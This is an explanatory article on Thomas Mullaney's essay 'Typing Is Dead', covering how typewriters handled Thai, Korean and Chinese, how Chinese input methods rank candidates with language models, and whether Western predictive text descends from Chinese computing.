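# Thomas S. Mullaney's "Typing Is Dead": Chinese input methods, autocompletion and language models

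## The essay and the keyboard problem it starts from

"Typing Is Dead" is a 2021 essay about how people write Chinese on computers. Its author, Thomas S. Mullaney, is a professor of history at Stanford University who studies modern China and the history of information technology. He later wrote a book on the subject, *The Chinese Computer* (2024). He argues that people who write Chinese on a computer stopped typing decades ago. Each key they press gives a program a clue to the character they want, rather than putting the key's letter on the screen. The program looks up the characters that fit the clues so far, and the writer picks one.

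The essay is the last of sixteen chapters in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, which Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021) edited for MIT Press. It begins on page 337 and closes the third part, "Where Will the Fire Spread?". The collection challenges the belief that computers are neutral tools. In his introduction, as quoted in Loeb's *Burn It All*, Mullaney warns against "narratives of techno-utopianism or technoneutrality", and other contributors examine the politics of cloud computing, voice assistants and video games. The chapter closest in subject to Mullaney's is Andrea Stanton's, on word processors that treat right-to-left languages as a deviation.

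Loeb, who studies the history of technology, called the book essential and liked that it didn't soften its criticisms with praise for Silicon Valley. He gave Mullaney's chapter one sentence, on the "pushback and creative solutions" that the QWERTY keyboard provoked. The magazine Strategy+Business listed the collection among its best business books of the year, according to the National Humanities Center's *Your Computer Is on Fire* page. Alex Lo, a newspaper columnist, discussed the essay more closely in *Autocomplete* (2021). He thought its history was obscure to most people and relevant to nearly all of them. The quotations from the essay below are as Lo gives them.

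### Why Chinese does not fit a keyboard

Written Chinese uses characters instead of an alphabet, and most characters stand for one syllable with its own meaning. *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, puts the total at more than 80,000. Most are rare, but thousands are common. A standard office typewriter of the 1920s had 42 keys and could print 84 symbols with the shift key, according to Cousin (1931), *Typewriting Machine*, a patent for a Thai keyboard. A set of 2,000 Chinese characters would take about two dozen such typewriters to print.

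Chatwin (2025) recalls in *The Race to Type in Chinese* that people thought a Chinese typewriter was impossible until somebody made one. But a typical machine had no Western-style keyboard. The Double Pigeon, which Singh (2020) describes in *How the QWERTY keyboard shapes the way we communicate*, held over 2,000 common characters as loose pieces of type in a tray, with the rest in extra trays at the side.

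An ordinary typewriter can't build each character out of brushstrokes either, even though calligraphers have long reduced the strokes to eight basic kinds, which would leave plenty of keys to spare. The carriage, the moving part that holds the paper, shifts along after every keystroke, so the second stroke of a character would land beside the first instead of across it.

Chinese can also be written in Latin letters. In the 1950s linguists in China devised Hanyu pinyin, or pinyin, which spells out the sounds of Mandarin. *Pieces That A Machine Can Comprehend*, a review in Contingent Magazine by someone who grew up with pinyin, explains that every elementary school in China teaches it to help children learn the characters. Pinyin has not replaced the characters, partly because so many of them sound alike. The words for "ten", "city" and "to be" are all *shi* in pinyin, and the last two even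 share a tone. Another reason is political. Speakers of Cantonese and other Chinese languages use the same characters but pronounce them differently, and many people have feared that a purely phonetic script would divide the country by language. Mullaney's earlier book *The Chinese Typewriter* (2017), excerpted in Whiki's *Mullaney 2017*, describes pinyin as something that "runs alongside and supports" character writing.

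A QWERTY typewriter works on two conditions. The first is that each key stands for one symbol, or two with the shift, and pressing the key prints that symbol. Mullaney calls this "depression equals impression" in the excerpt from his 2024 book that ChinaFile published as *China's Typing Triumph*. The second is that the carriage advances after each keystroke. People who write English rarely notice these conditions because English happens to meet both. Its letters follow one another in a line, they need not join, and an *a* looks the same whatever comes before it. A script with a short alphabet can still lack any of these features.

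### Altering the script to suit the machine

Many scripts did not fit the typewriter, and manufacturers mostly left the machine unchanged. "Typing Is Dead" describes engineers performing "invasive surgery" on the writing systems instead, "breaking bones, removing parts, and reordering pieces". Lo's South China Morning Post column relays three cases. Early Thai typewriters left out letters that did not fit. Korean letters stack into square syllable blocks, and designers tried cutting off the bottom half of the block or moving it to the right-hand side. Arabic letters join up and change shape with their neighbours, and Ottoman and Arab reformers proposed writing them separately.

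The Thai case is well documented, and the records support the essay in some detail. Abel Joseph Constant Cousin, a French priest in Bangkok, counted 94 characters that a Siamese typewriter ought to have: 44 consonants, 32 vowels, ten numerals and eight punctuation marks. Underwood's standard machine had room for 84. In his patent, Cousin drops some characters as "practically obsolete" and calls their omission a gain in simplicity. He also redraws letters that he keeps. He makes large ones squarer and gives several a pointed top, "like a gable roof", in place of the curved one they have in handwriting and print. Cousin said openly that he fitted the alphabet to the machine because Siam would buy few typewriters, and new dies and fixtures for a larger model would have cost too much.

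Thai puts many vowels and all its tone marks above or below a consonant, so a typewriter whose carriage advanced after every keystroke could not have written the script. Cousin's keyboard has "silent" keys, which print a mark without moving the carriage, and he treats the mechanism as already well known. In *The Keyboard Layouts and Input Method of the Thai Language*, Koanantakool (1993) calls them dead keys and says Thai typewriters relied on them heavily. The advance was therefore a default that a mechanic could switch off key by key. This was enough for Thai because each mark has a more or less fixed place above or below its consonant, but it would not have been enough for Chinese, where the same stroke appears at many sizes and in many positions.

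The other complication is that the first Thai typewriter was not a Remington and had no shift key. Edwin McFarland, the Bangkok-born son of an American missionary, developed it in the early 1890s with the Smith Premier company, whose machines had a separate key for every symbol, 84 in all. He still dropped two consonants, Khor Khuat and Kor Kon, whose sounds other letters already covered, according to the Bangkok Post's *Key development*. The cutting therefore began before the shift keyboard arrived in Siam, though the pressure grew when it did. In 1915 Smith Premier replaced its double keyboard with the single-shift design that English-language buyers preferred, and Mullaney's 2017 book describes how features of Thai that had caused no difficulty on the old machines then became "problems". Wonic Leigh, a Korean American, had also used an 84-key Smith Premier to build a Korean typewriter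 in the 1910s, with five sets of letters for different positions in the block. One kind of typewriter excluded these scripts, but people had built other kinds.

Educated, progressive people in the countries concerned were often the keenest to alter their scripts, so the changes were not always imposed by foreigners. Lo reports this as one of the essay's more interesting points. McFarland was working for the Siamese court; Prince Damrong had sent him to the United States to get a typewriter made, as one of a series of modernising projects. In Korea, the linguist Ju Si-gyeong recommended in 1914 that letters run in a row, arguing that this was better for writing and printing. Singh finds a similar pattern across Asia, where inventors and politicians used the struggle with the keyboard to advance their own regional causes.

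It is harder to say how much of this was about typewriters. For Chinese, at least, the keyboard seems to have been one of several pressures to abandon characters. Chen Duxiu, one of the Chinese intellectuals who wanted to abolish them, called characters the "nests and lairs in which poisonous and corrupt thoughts reside", which is a complaint about Confucian culture, not typewriters. Mao Zedong also wanted at one time to move Chinese to the Latin alphabet, and Lo concedes that he may not have had the typewriter in mind.

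Lo reads the episode as an aspect of Western imperialism, a phrase he notes Mullaney never uses in the essay. In his 2017 book, Mullaney considered a similar label, "linguistic imperialism", and found that it did not quite fit. The standard typewriter eventually accommodated Thai, Arabic and Hebrew, with compromises, but not Chinese, and manufacturers blamed the script. Mullaney therefore separates Chinese from all scripts whose signs stand for sounds, whether Western or not.

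### Paul David's different question

Lo compares the essay with the best-known scholarly account of QWERTY, an economics paper titled *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. In it, David (1985) asked why a poor arrangement of letters had lasted a century. Christopher Sholes, the Milwaukee printer who began the design in the 1860s, had rearranged the alphabet to keep the typebars from jamming. QWERTY prevailed even though, by the 1890s, some machines without typebars had a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the home row that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

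David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people who knew its keys, and trainees benefited most from learning the layout that most offices had. Each decision to use QWERTY therefore made the next one more likely. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so rival makers adopted QWERTY, and the matter was largely settled by the mid-1890s. David calls such a process path-dependent, meaning that remote and partly accidental events steer the outcome and nobody later has enough reason to change course alone. As evidence that the outcome was bad, he cites the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.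 Other economists have disputed how much better Dvorak's layout was.

Mullaney's complaint holds whichever side of that dispute is right. David uses "the wrong system" to mean an order of Latin letters that slows down people typing English. If Dvorak had replaced QWERTY, a Thai typist would still have had 42 keys for 94 characters, and a Chinese typist would have been no better off.

David's mechanism applies beyond the question he asked, though. It partly explains why the double keyboard disappeared, and Cousin's worry about the cost of special dies is an example of the scale economies David describes. Thailand also had a case like QWERTY. In the 1960s Sarit Pattajoti counted letters in Thai texts and designed a layout that gave the right little finger less work. Koanantakool estimates that it was about 27 percent faster. The cabinet made it the official standard, but private firms kept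 the layout their typists knew, and the new one faded from the market. Mullaney's and David's arguments are compatible, since David assumes that a key prints a letter and asks which letter it should be.

### The argument in steps

People working on Chinese could not take that for granted, and the essay's main claim comes out of what they did about it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The QWERTY typewriter excluded many of the world's scripts, or admitted them only after engineers had altered them.
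2. Engineers working on Chinese changed what a keystroke does. A key no longer prints a symbol; it supplies a clue for finding one.
3. To write by giving clues and confirming a match is to retrieve text, and retrieving is not typing.
4. The same way of writing has since spread to people who use other scripts, English included.
5. Typing is therefore dead, in China for decades already and more and more elsewhere.

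For step 2, the essay goes back to 1947 and the MingKwai, a typewriter by the Chinese author Lin Yutang that Mullaney describes as "a mechanical Chinese character retrieval system". One of the most important people involved, Samuel Caldwell of MIT, knew no Chinese, so "Chinese engineers" would be too narrow a name for the group.

The first step of the argument holds well enough for Thai if "excluded" is replaced with a milder word, and it holds fully for Chinese and the standard keyboard. Historical evidence can't settle the third step, because it depends on defining "typing" as pressing a key to get the symbol on that key, and most people use the word more loosely. Under the strict definition, Mullaney can write that every computer user in China is a "retrieval writer" and that "In China, 'typing' has been dead for decades".

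Step 4 is easy to confuse with a bolder claim. Lo writes that the software that guesses the rest of a word in WhatsApp or Google is "partly inspired" by the early work on Chinese. That claim is about the software's origins, and it could be false even if everyone who writes English now writes by retrieval. The conclusion requires only that writing by retrieval has spread.

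## How Chinese input works, and whether it is still typing

In the 1920s, Chinese scholars were arguing about how to arrange characters so that readers could find one in a dictionary, phone book or card catalogue as fast as English readers find a word by its spelling. Lin Yutang, later a bestselling author in English and Chinese, had his own scheme, and by the early 1930s he was asking whether a system for finding characters could also be used to type them. Mullaney told this story to Cheng in *Typing Chinese*, a 2025 podcast episode.

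The resulting machine, the MingKwai ("clear and fast"), dates from 1947. It was only slightly larger than a Western typewriter and had 72 keys. *The Uncanny Keyboard*, an excerpt from Mullaney's 2017 book, explains how it worked. The operator first pressed one of 36 upper keys, which turned the gears inside but printed nothing. Pressing one of 28 lower keys turned the gears again and moved as many as eight characters into a small window that Lin called the "Magic Eye". The operator then pressed one of eight number keys to print the character with that number. The upper and lower keys stood for parts of characters, according to Made in China Journal's *Lost and Found* (2025), so the operator described a character's shape and then selected it from the window.

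Three keystrokes of this kind can distinguish at most 36 × 28 × 8 = 8,064 characters. Lin's machine could reputedly produce 90,000, so most of those presumably had to be put together from separately printed parts.

"Typing Is Dead" draws a general pattern from the MingKwai. Lo's column in the South China Morning Post gives this pattern as "criteria, candidacy, confirmation". The first two keys supply the criteria, the characters in the window are the candidates, and the number key confirms one. Operators of the older tray machines searched by eye, and Lin moved most of that search into the gears. The same two keys always brought up the same characters in the same places, so the machine's accuracy, which Lo calls unclear, was not an issue. It becomes one only when a program has to put the likeliest candidate first.

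The MingKwai was a commercial failure. Lin spent more than $120,000 on it, and it stalled when he showed it to Remington's executives. The Mergenthaler Linotype Company took over the only prototype in 1948 but never put the machine into production. Historians thought the prototype was lost until January 2025, when a Long Island couple found it among family belongings. Stanford University announced in *MingKwai prototype, the ‘origin of Chinese computing,’ finds a home at Stanford* (2025) that its libraries had acquired it. Nobody dares to operate it or take it apart, so researchers have scanned it with a medical CT scanner, hoping to build a working copy (Stanford Magazine, *The Mystery of the MingKwai*, 2026).

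### From keystrokes to characters

Most people in China now use pinyin input. To write 事实 (*shìshí*, "fact"), a user can press S-H-I-S-H-I on an ordinary QWERTY keyboard. The input method editor, or IME, receives each keystroke before the word processor does and starts suggesting words before the user finishes typing. In a 2016 interview with the historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom, Mullaney described how this works in Sogou Pinyin, then the most popular IME. After the user types Q, the menu shows words that begin with that sound, such as *Qingdao*. After U, it narrows to words that begin with *qu*.

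The program then divides the letters into syllables. *Shishi* can only be divided into *shi* and *shi*, but *fangan* could be *fang'an* (方案, "plan") or *fan'gan* (反感, "dislike"). *Tracing a Loose Wordhood for Chinese Input Method Engine* (2017) reports that statistics about which syllables tend to follow one another give the correct division more than 98 percent of the time.

The input method then looks up words that match the letters. Pinyin users normally leave out the tones, so *shishi* fits at least four common words: 事实 ("fact"), 实施 ("implement"), 时事 ("current affairs") and 试试 ("have a try"). Users can also leave out letters, entering *bj* for *Beijing*, but *Exploring and Adapting Chinese GPT to Pinyin Input Method* (2022) points out that abbreviation makes the number of possible matches grow exponentially.

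To rank the matches, the program needs to know which text the user most probably wants, given the keys and whatever comes before them. Chen and Lee (2000), in *A New Statistical Approach to Chinese Pinyin Input*, set out a statistical answer at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. In simplified form, the rule is to choose the text *c* that maximises

P(*c* | preceding text) × P(keys | *c*)

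where the bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that this text comes next. The second is the probability that someone who wanted this text would press these keys. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that the keys depend only on the text the user has in mind. The theorem also requires dividing by the overall probability of the keys, but that number is the same for every candidate and can't change their order. Suzuki (2012) calls this a noisy channel model: the intended text passes through an unreliable channel, here the user's fingers, and the program works backwards from what comes out.

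The first factor comes from a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to pieces of text given the text before them. Chen and Lee used a trigram model, which uses only the two preceding words and gets its probabilities by counting. Suppose a large collection of Chinese text contains 我想 ("I want to", two words in Chinese) 1,000 times, and 试试 follows it 30 times. The model then gives 试试 a probability of 30/1,000, or 0.03, after 我想. For a longer passage, it multiplies the probabilities of the words. It also has to reserve a little probability for combinations that never occur in the collection, since otherwise a new sentence containing one would get a probability of zero.

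The table shows how the words before *shishi* affect the first factor. All the probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | Meaning | After 这是 ("this is") | After 我想 ("I want to") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 事实 | fact | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 实施 | implement | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 时事 | current affairs | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 试试 | have a try | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

All four words have the same spelling, so the second factor is the same for each, say 0.9, leaving 0.1 for slips and abbreviations. After 这是, "fact" scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and ranks first. When the user presses the same keys after 我想, "fact" scores 0.00018 and falls to third, while "have a try" ranks first with 0.027.

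The second factor matters when the user makes a mistake. Someone who has written 这把椅子很 ("this chair is very") probably wants 舒适 (*shushi*, "comfortable") but may hit I instead of U, the key beside it, and type *shishi* ("fact"). If "comfortable" has a probability of 0.2 after those words, and people make this slip once in a hundred times, it scores 0.002. "Fact" matches the keys but hardly ever follows "very". If its probability there is 0.00001, it scores slightly less than that, so a program that considers near misses will put "comfortable" first. In *Spelling correction in pinyin input*, the same two researchers, Lee and Chen, trained their model of such slips on real typists' errors and let it adapt to the individual.

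The user confirms the first candidate, usually with the space bar, or picks another by number. This choice shows what the user meant by those keys, and the program can use it to improve its later rankings.

Programs vary in how much preceding text they use. In *Chinese Pinyin Aided IME, Input What You Have Not Keystroked Yet*, Huang and Zhao (2018) observed that IMEs usually worked from the current entry alone, and built a neural network that also used the user's earlier entries. Better language models also improve conversion. In *PERT*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) improved it significantly by using a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and improved it further by combining the Transformer with the older counting method.

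Wubi, which Wang Yongmin developed in the 1980s, relies much less on this kind of guessing. In this structure-based method, the keys stand for strokes and parts of characters. To enter 明 ("bright"), which consists of 日 and 月, a user types J for the first part and E for the second. No character needs more than four keystrokes, and few share a full code, so an expert seldom has to look at a list. However, users must learn where the parts are on the keyboard and how to break each character into them. Pinyin input needs no such training, but it leaves more candidates to choose from.

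### Where typing stops

In his 2024 book, Mullaney calls this way of writing hypography. Zhu (2026), in *Thomas S. Mullaney, The Chinese Computer*, explains that the user enters symbols solely to retrieve other symbols, and the entered symbols then vanish. Both pinyin and Wubi fit this definition. It is less clear that fitting the definition makes a method something other than typing.

The most common case, in which the user spells out every syllable, is awkward for Mullaney's claim that typing is dead. To enter *shishi*, the user presses S and an *s* appears on the screen, then presses H and an *h* appears, and so on to the end of the word. Up to that point the user is typing in the strictest sense, though in pinyin. Retrieval starts when the program turns the pinyin into characters. Mullaney can fairly reply that none of those letters remain in the finished text, but it would be more exact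 to say that the user types and then retrieves.

Japanese users mostly do the same, spelling a word by its sound and choosing among the characters that fit. A Korean keyboard, by contrast, has keys for the letters of the Korean alphabet, and the software stacks these into square blocks by fixed rules. The letters change size and position, but they all stay in the text and the user has nothing to choose. Zhu reports that Mullaney finds hypography in Korean as well. On the definition above, though, ordinary Korean input is typing, with software doing the stacking that typewriter designers found difficult.

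Court stenographers press several keys at once to record a syllable or a word, and a computer looks up the English for each combination. Mullaney reasonably counts this as hypography, since the codes are replaced by ordinary spelling. But a stenographer's dictionary normally has one entry for each combination, so the process involves criteria but hardly any candidacy or confirmation.

A phone keyboard that turns *teh* into *the* raises the opposite problem, because the user meant to type and each key bears the letter it is supposed to produce. Yet the program treats the keystrokes as evidence about the intended word, much as a pinyin IME does, and Lee and Chen say their correction method applies to any language. When the user makes no slip, the result is the same as if they had typed it. Whether this counts as typing depends on whether one goes by the user's intention or by what the software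 does.

John Cayley, in *From Typewriting to Hypowriting?*, a review of the 2024 book, objects to the distinction itself. Mullaney writes that Chinese computer users work in code all the time. Cayley answers that every writer does, because no written mark is immediately identical with what it means. He adds that calling hypography a lower level of writing "doesn't render it different in kind". Mullaney concedes part of this in the book. In the ChinaFile excerpt, he calls the immediacy of alphabetic typing a "mythology", since pressing Q only closes a circuit that could do anything. He thinks people can forget this when they type in English but are constantly reminded of it when they type in Chinese.

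The contrast is therefore one of degree, but the difference is large. A practised English typist can write a page with the screen switched off and be fairly sure of what is on it. A Wubi expert could come close, but a pinyin user could not, because the text depends on how the program has ranked the candidates. The essay's distinction between typing and retrieving therefore describes a real difference for pinyin. It fits Wubi less well, because the expert has a fixed sequence of keys for each character and the result depends little on the program's ranking.

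### Whether extra steps save time

Mullaney also argues that indirect input can be faster. In 2016 the writer Ted Chiang called the Chinese script a millstone around the neck of Chinese culture, partly because it was supposedly hard to use with keyboards. In a reply carried by ChinaFile, Mullaney called such arguments "Orientalism 2.0", old prejudices restated in technical terms, and ranked Chinese characters among the fastest and most successful scripts of the digital age. He told Wasserstrom that Chinese had "conquered the alphabet", because people in China used the QWERTY keyboard as a "smart" device while people in the West used it as a dumb one.

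David Moser, who teaches at Beijing Capital Normal University, disagreed. In *Backward Thinking about Orientalism and Chinese Characters*, he wrote that the common input methods were "still cumbersome" compared with alphabetic typing, because the user had to enter the sound and then pick the character from a menu. He argued that programmers had needed more than two decades of hard work to get even that far, so they deserved the credit and the script did not, just as spell-checkers don't prove that English spelling is sensible. He also found it odd to say that characters had conquered the alphabet when most people entered them with pinyin.

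The disagreement is partly about different questions. Chiang doubted that the script could work with computers, and the widespread use of characters online shows that it can. But their use online doesn't show how much effort writing them takes, which was Moser's concern. Moser has since changed his mind about input. In *The Chinese Computer*, his 2026 review of Mullaney's book, he says that for him "the problem of character input has effectively been solved".

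The book's main example of fast input is Huang Zhenyu, who used Wubi in a national input contest in 2013. By Mullaney's account, he won with 221.9 characters a minute over 20 minutes and entered the first 31 in roughly five seconds. Mullaney equates the overall speed with more than 200 English words a minute, which he says nobody using QWERTY in English can match. That conversion counts nearly every character as a word. Many Chinese words have two characters, as all four *shishi* words do, and at two characters a word Huang's speed comes to about 111 words a minute. Jonathan Smith, commenting under Moser's review, arrives at a similar figure and also disputes that Huang won, naming Wang Shihui as the champion. Huang's speed isn't clear evidence that Chinese is faster, but even the lower figure suggests that an expert can write Chinese about as fast as a professional typist writes English,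 which is remarkable given where Chinese input started.

The record is also little evidence about prediction, since Wubi is fast mainly because its users memorise short codes. An extra step saves time only if it removes more work than it adds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a keystroke takes 0.15 seconds. Entering *ss* instead of *shishi* saves four keystrokes, or 0.6 seconds. If the user then needs an extra 0.7 seconds to find the word in a longer list, the shortcut is slower overall. Peter Cyrus, another commenter on the review, reports that *zhg*, a natural abbreviation for *Zhongguo* ("China"), has more than 100 two-syllable matches in even a small dictionary. Abbreviation saves time when the text is predictable enough for the right candidate to come first.

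Moser doesn't deny that Wubi is fast, but he argues that most people don't want it. They already know pinyin, would have to learn Wubi from scratch, and care more about ease than speed, just as most drivers want a reliable car rather than a racing car. For the same reason, stenography never became the normal way to write English, though it is faster than ordinary typing. Moser seems right about most users, and this limits what Huang's result can show. Extra steps can save time for someone who has trained hard, but for everyone else the main achievement of Chinese input is that it is easy and fast enough.

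### Forgetting the characters

One drawback of easy input is that many people who write Chinese every day can't write some characters by hand. This is called character amnesia, or *tibiwangzi*, "lifting the brush and forgetting the character". A pinyin user has to know how a word sounds and recognise the right characters in a list, but never has to produce their strokes. English typists are less likely to forget how to write a word by hand, since they have only 26 letters to remember and practise the spelling as they type.

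The evidence on how commonly people forget how to write characters is mostly anecdotal. Moser says that virtually all his Chinese students, colleagues and acquaintances admit to it. State media found it worrying enough to put on contests such as *Chinese Character Heroes*, in which schoolchildren write characters from memory. This suggests that the experience is widespread, but doesn't show how many characters people forget, or how often. It is also uncertain how much computers contribute, because by Moser's account people were forgetting characters for centuries before pinyin input made the problem worse. A good test would be to compare people who use Wubi with people who use pinyin. If the input method is to blame, Wubi users should forget less, because they have to think about the parts of a character to enter it.

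Mullaney opens his 2024 book with character amnesia, the loss of the ability to write characters by hand, which he doesn't regard as illiteracy. If hundreds of millions of people had lost the ability to write, he asks, who is producing all the Chinese on the internet? He doubts that anyone would call Huang illiterate for being unable to write his contest text with a pen. Cayley gives the loss more weight because handwriting in China is closely tied to calligraphy, its most prestigious visual art. Moser grants that there is a cultural loss, but his students tell him it doesn't bother them, and they use their phones to look up characters they've forgotten.

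## Where autocompletion came from and how far it has spread

Typing Chinese made guessing software a daily necessity in China, and phones have since brought similar software to people who write English. Four claims about this are often conflated: that machines for writing Chinese had autocompletion first, that Western predictive text descends from those machines, that Chinese gains more from prediction than English does, and that everyone now writes as Chinese users do. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

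### The Sinotype

Samuel Caldwell, the MIT engineer who knew no Chinese, specialised in logical circuits. Mullaney describes how Caldwell came to work on Chinese input in *How Cold War rivalry helped launch the Chinese computer* (2019), an essay republished by The Next Web. Over dinner with his Chinese students, Caldwell learned that people write each character with the same strokes in the same order. He saw this as a kind of spelling that a circuit could look up. Yang Lien-sheng, a professor of Far Eastern languages at Harvard, worked out the spelling of about 2,000 common characters, and the two men settled on 22 basic strokes, few enough to fit on an ordinary typewriter keyboard. The operator of Caldwell's 1959 machine, the Sinotype, typed a character's strokes in order, and the machine found the character in a photographic store.

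Caldwell then noticed that the operator seldom had to enter all of a character's strokes. He called the shortest sequence that singled out a character its "minimum spelling". According to Lo's South China Morning Post column on "Typing Is Dead", the median minimum spelling for 2,121 characters was between five and six strokes. Some characters in Caldwell's sample that took 11 strokes to write in full could be identified with only five.

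A later machine from the same project also had this feature, and Army Materiel Command's *Three-Language Ideographic Composing Machine* (1968) describes how it worked. If the first five strokes of a 20-stroke character matched no other character in the machine's vocabulary, the keyboard locked after the fifth and the character appeared on a screen. The operator pressed a bar to photograph it. If the wrong character appeared, the right one was not in the machine. When the strokes of a short character also began a longer one, the machine displayed the short one but left the keyboard unlocked.

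None of this involves probability. Suppose a machine's dictionary contains only *crocodile*, *crocus* and *crown*, and the user has written "The gardener planted a".

| Letters entered | Words that still fit | Completion by unique prefix | Statistical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | crocodile, crocus, crown | nothing yet | crocus |
| croc | crocodile, crocus | nothing yet | crocus |
| croco | crocodile | crocodile | crocodile |

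A statistical program can offer *crocus* after one letter, at the risk of being wrong. Caldwell's method ignores the preceding words and produces nothing until a single match remains, so a user who wants *crocus* has to enter five of its six letters. The method also needs more keystrokes as the vocabulary grows. After *crocodilian* is added, for example, *croco* is no longer enough for *crocodile*.

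Stroke order isn't a very efficient code. With 22 keys, three keystrokes allow 22³ = 10,648 combinations, so a purpose-made code could have distinguished all 2,121 characters in three keystrokes. Caldwell's needed nearly twice as many because so many characters begin with the same strokes. Its advantage was that anyone who could write Chinese by hand already knew it.

Caldwell, who died in 1960, thought such a machine could compose Chinese at least as fast as people composed English, but this looks doubtful. The later Army machine accepted up to 600 strokes a minute. At that limit, a character with five or six strokes takes about 0.65 seconds, including the press on the bar, so a typist could produce roughly 92 characters, or 46 two-character words, a minute. The same keystroke rate would produce about 100 English words a minute. The later machine also had single keys for common groups of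 strokes, which would have narrowed the gap. The Sinotype itself was slow, hard to maintain and too sensitive to knocks, and the Army never formally tested it.

Caldwell still has a good claim to being first. History of Information's *Samuel H, Caldwell Develops the Sinotype* credits him with the first autocompletion. Mullaney writes in his 2024 book, as quoted in The World of Chinese's *Why Do Chinese Speakers Use QWERTY Keyboards*, that autocompletion "was first invented in the arena of Chinese computing". Mullaney's critics have not named an earlier machine. The phrase "arena of Chinese computing" is suitably careful, because the script was Chinese but the inventor was American, and the US Army and Air Force helped pay for the work in the hope of printing propaganda leaflets.

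### Typists who arranged characters by sequence

Mullaney's other candidate for the origin of prediction is a group of typists in 1950s China. Finding one character among the more than 2,500 on their old tray machines was slow, according to Caixin Global's *How Chinese Typewriters Led Way to Predictive Text on Smartphones* (2016). The typists therefore began to rearrange their trays, placing characters that often followed one another side by side, as in the words for "revolution" (*geming*) and "socialism" (*shehui zhuyi*), according to Gloria Davies's review of *The Chinese Typewriter* in Pacific Affairs. After printing 革 (*ge*), a typist could find 命 (*ming*) in the next slot.

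Mullaney calls this "anticipation logic" and treats it as a precursor of predictive text. McClure (2012), in a report for Stanford, went further and wrote that China had had predictive text since Mao was in power. The typists did use the same kind of information as a simple language model, because they arranged their trays according to which characters were likely to follow which. Western printers had long kept their most common letters within easy reach, but that arrangement was based only on how often each letter occurred.

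But the tray could not suggest characters, so the typist still had to find and print every one. Each character also had at most eight neighbours in the grid, however many others might follow it, and the arrangement changed only when somebody moved the metal. The Sinotype completed entries, but without using any information about what was likely. Predictive text needs a machine that combines statistics with completion, and in the 1950s these were still the work of separate groups.

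That took Chinese engineers several more decades. Mullaney gives the history in an essay for the South China Morning Post. Until the 1980s, engineers considered pinyin the worst basis for input, because its spellings were long and a single one could fit many characters (*dian* fits more than two dozen). Zhi Bingyi, a Shanghai engineer, based his input system on the structure of characters, but he included a few dozen two-letter codes for whole words, such as AQ for *anquan* (安全, "safety"). No Mandarin syllable is spelled *aq*, so the computer could tell that the user wanted a two-character word. There are far fewer two-character words with the initials A and Q than characters pronounced *an* or *quan*. Pinyin worked badly for single characters but well for longer stretches of text, if the computer had a large dictionary of words. Engineers compiled many such dictionaries from the mid-1980s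 on.

In the early 1990s, a version of the Chinese operating system CCDOS came with a floppy disc whose name Mullaney translates as the "Library of Connected Thoughts". After the user entered 联 ("to connect"), the program offered 合, 邦 and 络, each of which forms a common word with it. If the user chose 合, making "united", the program could then offer 国, making "United Nations". This is predictive text in the strict sense, because the program suggested the next character before the user pressed any key for it.

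In a passage quoted by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Mullaney writes that by the 1990s Chinese predictive text had "in effect mastered" predicting the next character. This seems generous, since Sogou reported around 2013 that IMEs running on the user's own computer got only 62.5 percent of long sentences right, even though they had the user's keystrokes to work from. Sogou's cloud service, which drew on far more text, raised this to 84 percent.

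### The evidence for descent

Caldwell could have been first without influencing anyone outside Chinese computing. Mullaney's claims about that wider influence have become stronger over time. He ended the 2019 essay by wondering how much better autocompletion might be if alphabetic computing had "set off on the path" as early as Chinese computing had, which suggests two separate paths. In the 2021 chapter, as Lo quotes it, he called the framework that Lin and Caldwell laid down foundational "for Chinese computing". In the book excerpt that ChinaFile published in 2024, he wrote that today's predictive text, including in alphabetic languages, "owes its direct lineage" to Chinese input methods.

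Mullaney cites no document for this in the excerpt. A patent or technical report by a Western designer who had studied a Chinese system would be good evidence, as would an engineer who moved from one field to the other. The Sinotype project passed through organisations where such contact was possible, including IBM, RCA and the RAND Corporation. But its direct successors, Sinotype II and III, were systems for Chinese. At least one later patent discusses Caldwell's, and it is also for a way of entering Chinese. Mullaney also says in the excerpt that even the inventors of the most successful Chinese IMEs never suggested that English should copy them.

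Western engineers also had their own reasons to develop these techniques. Around 1970, users of the American operating system TENEX could type the start of a command and press Escape, and the system filled in the rest if only one command matched. This applied Caldwell's principle to a list of commands. In the 1980s, researchers worked on word prediction for people with physical disabilities, for whom every keystroke could be an effort. At the University of Calgary, John Darragh, Ian Witten and Mark James developed the Reactive Keyboard, which used the text so far to predict what the user would enter next. They described it in 1990, at about the time CCDOS acquired its library. It is therefore far from clear that predictive text in the strict sense appeared first in Chinese.

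T9, the system on many mobile phones from the late 1990s, grew out of work on communication aids for disabled people. A phone has three or four letters on each number key, and the user pressed a key once for each letter. Chatwin gives the example of 4-3-5-5-6 for *hello*. The sequence 4-6-6-3 fits *good*, *home* and *gone*, so the phone offered the most common word and the user could move on to the next. This is the same pattern of criteria, candidates and confirmation as Lin Yutang's. But the resemblance alone is weak evidence that T9 descended from his method, because a phone keypad has too few keys for English, just as a QWERTY keyboard has too few for Chinese, and engineers facing the same shortage could well have found the same solution independently.

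Some historians accept the lineage anyway. Jeffrey Yost, a historian of computing at the University of Minnesota, wrote in his 2025 review of Mullaney's *The Chinese Computer* that Chinese language processing is the basis of the autocompletion now found everywhere. Even Moser thanks "the Chinese" for predictive text in his review of the book, though an earlier Language Log post, *The impact of phonetic inputting on Chinese languages*, had said he would expose the idea as a fallacy. Neither review adds independent evidence.

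Mullaney makes a bigger claim at the end of the book: "It was China and the non-Western world that saved the Western-designed computer." He means that computers could not have spread much beyond Europe and the Americas without many inventions, including input methods, autocompletion, predictive text, modified printer drivers and software that joins Arabic letters.

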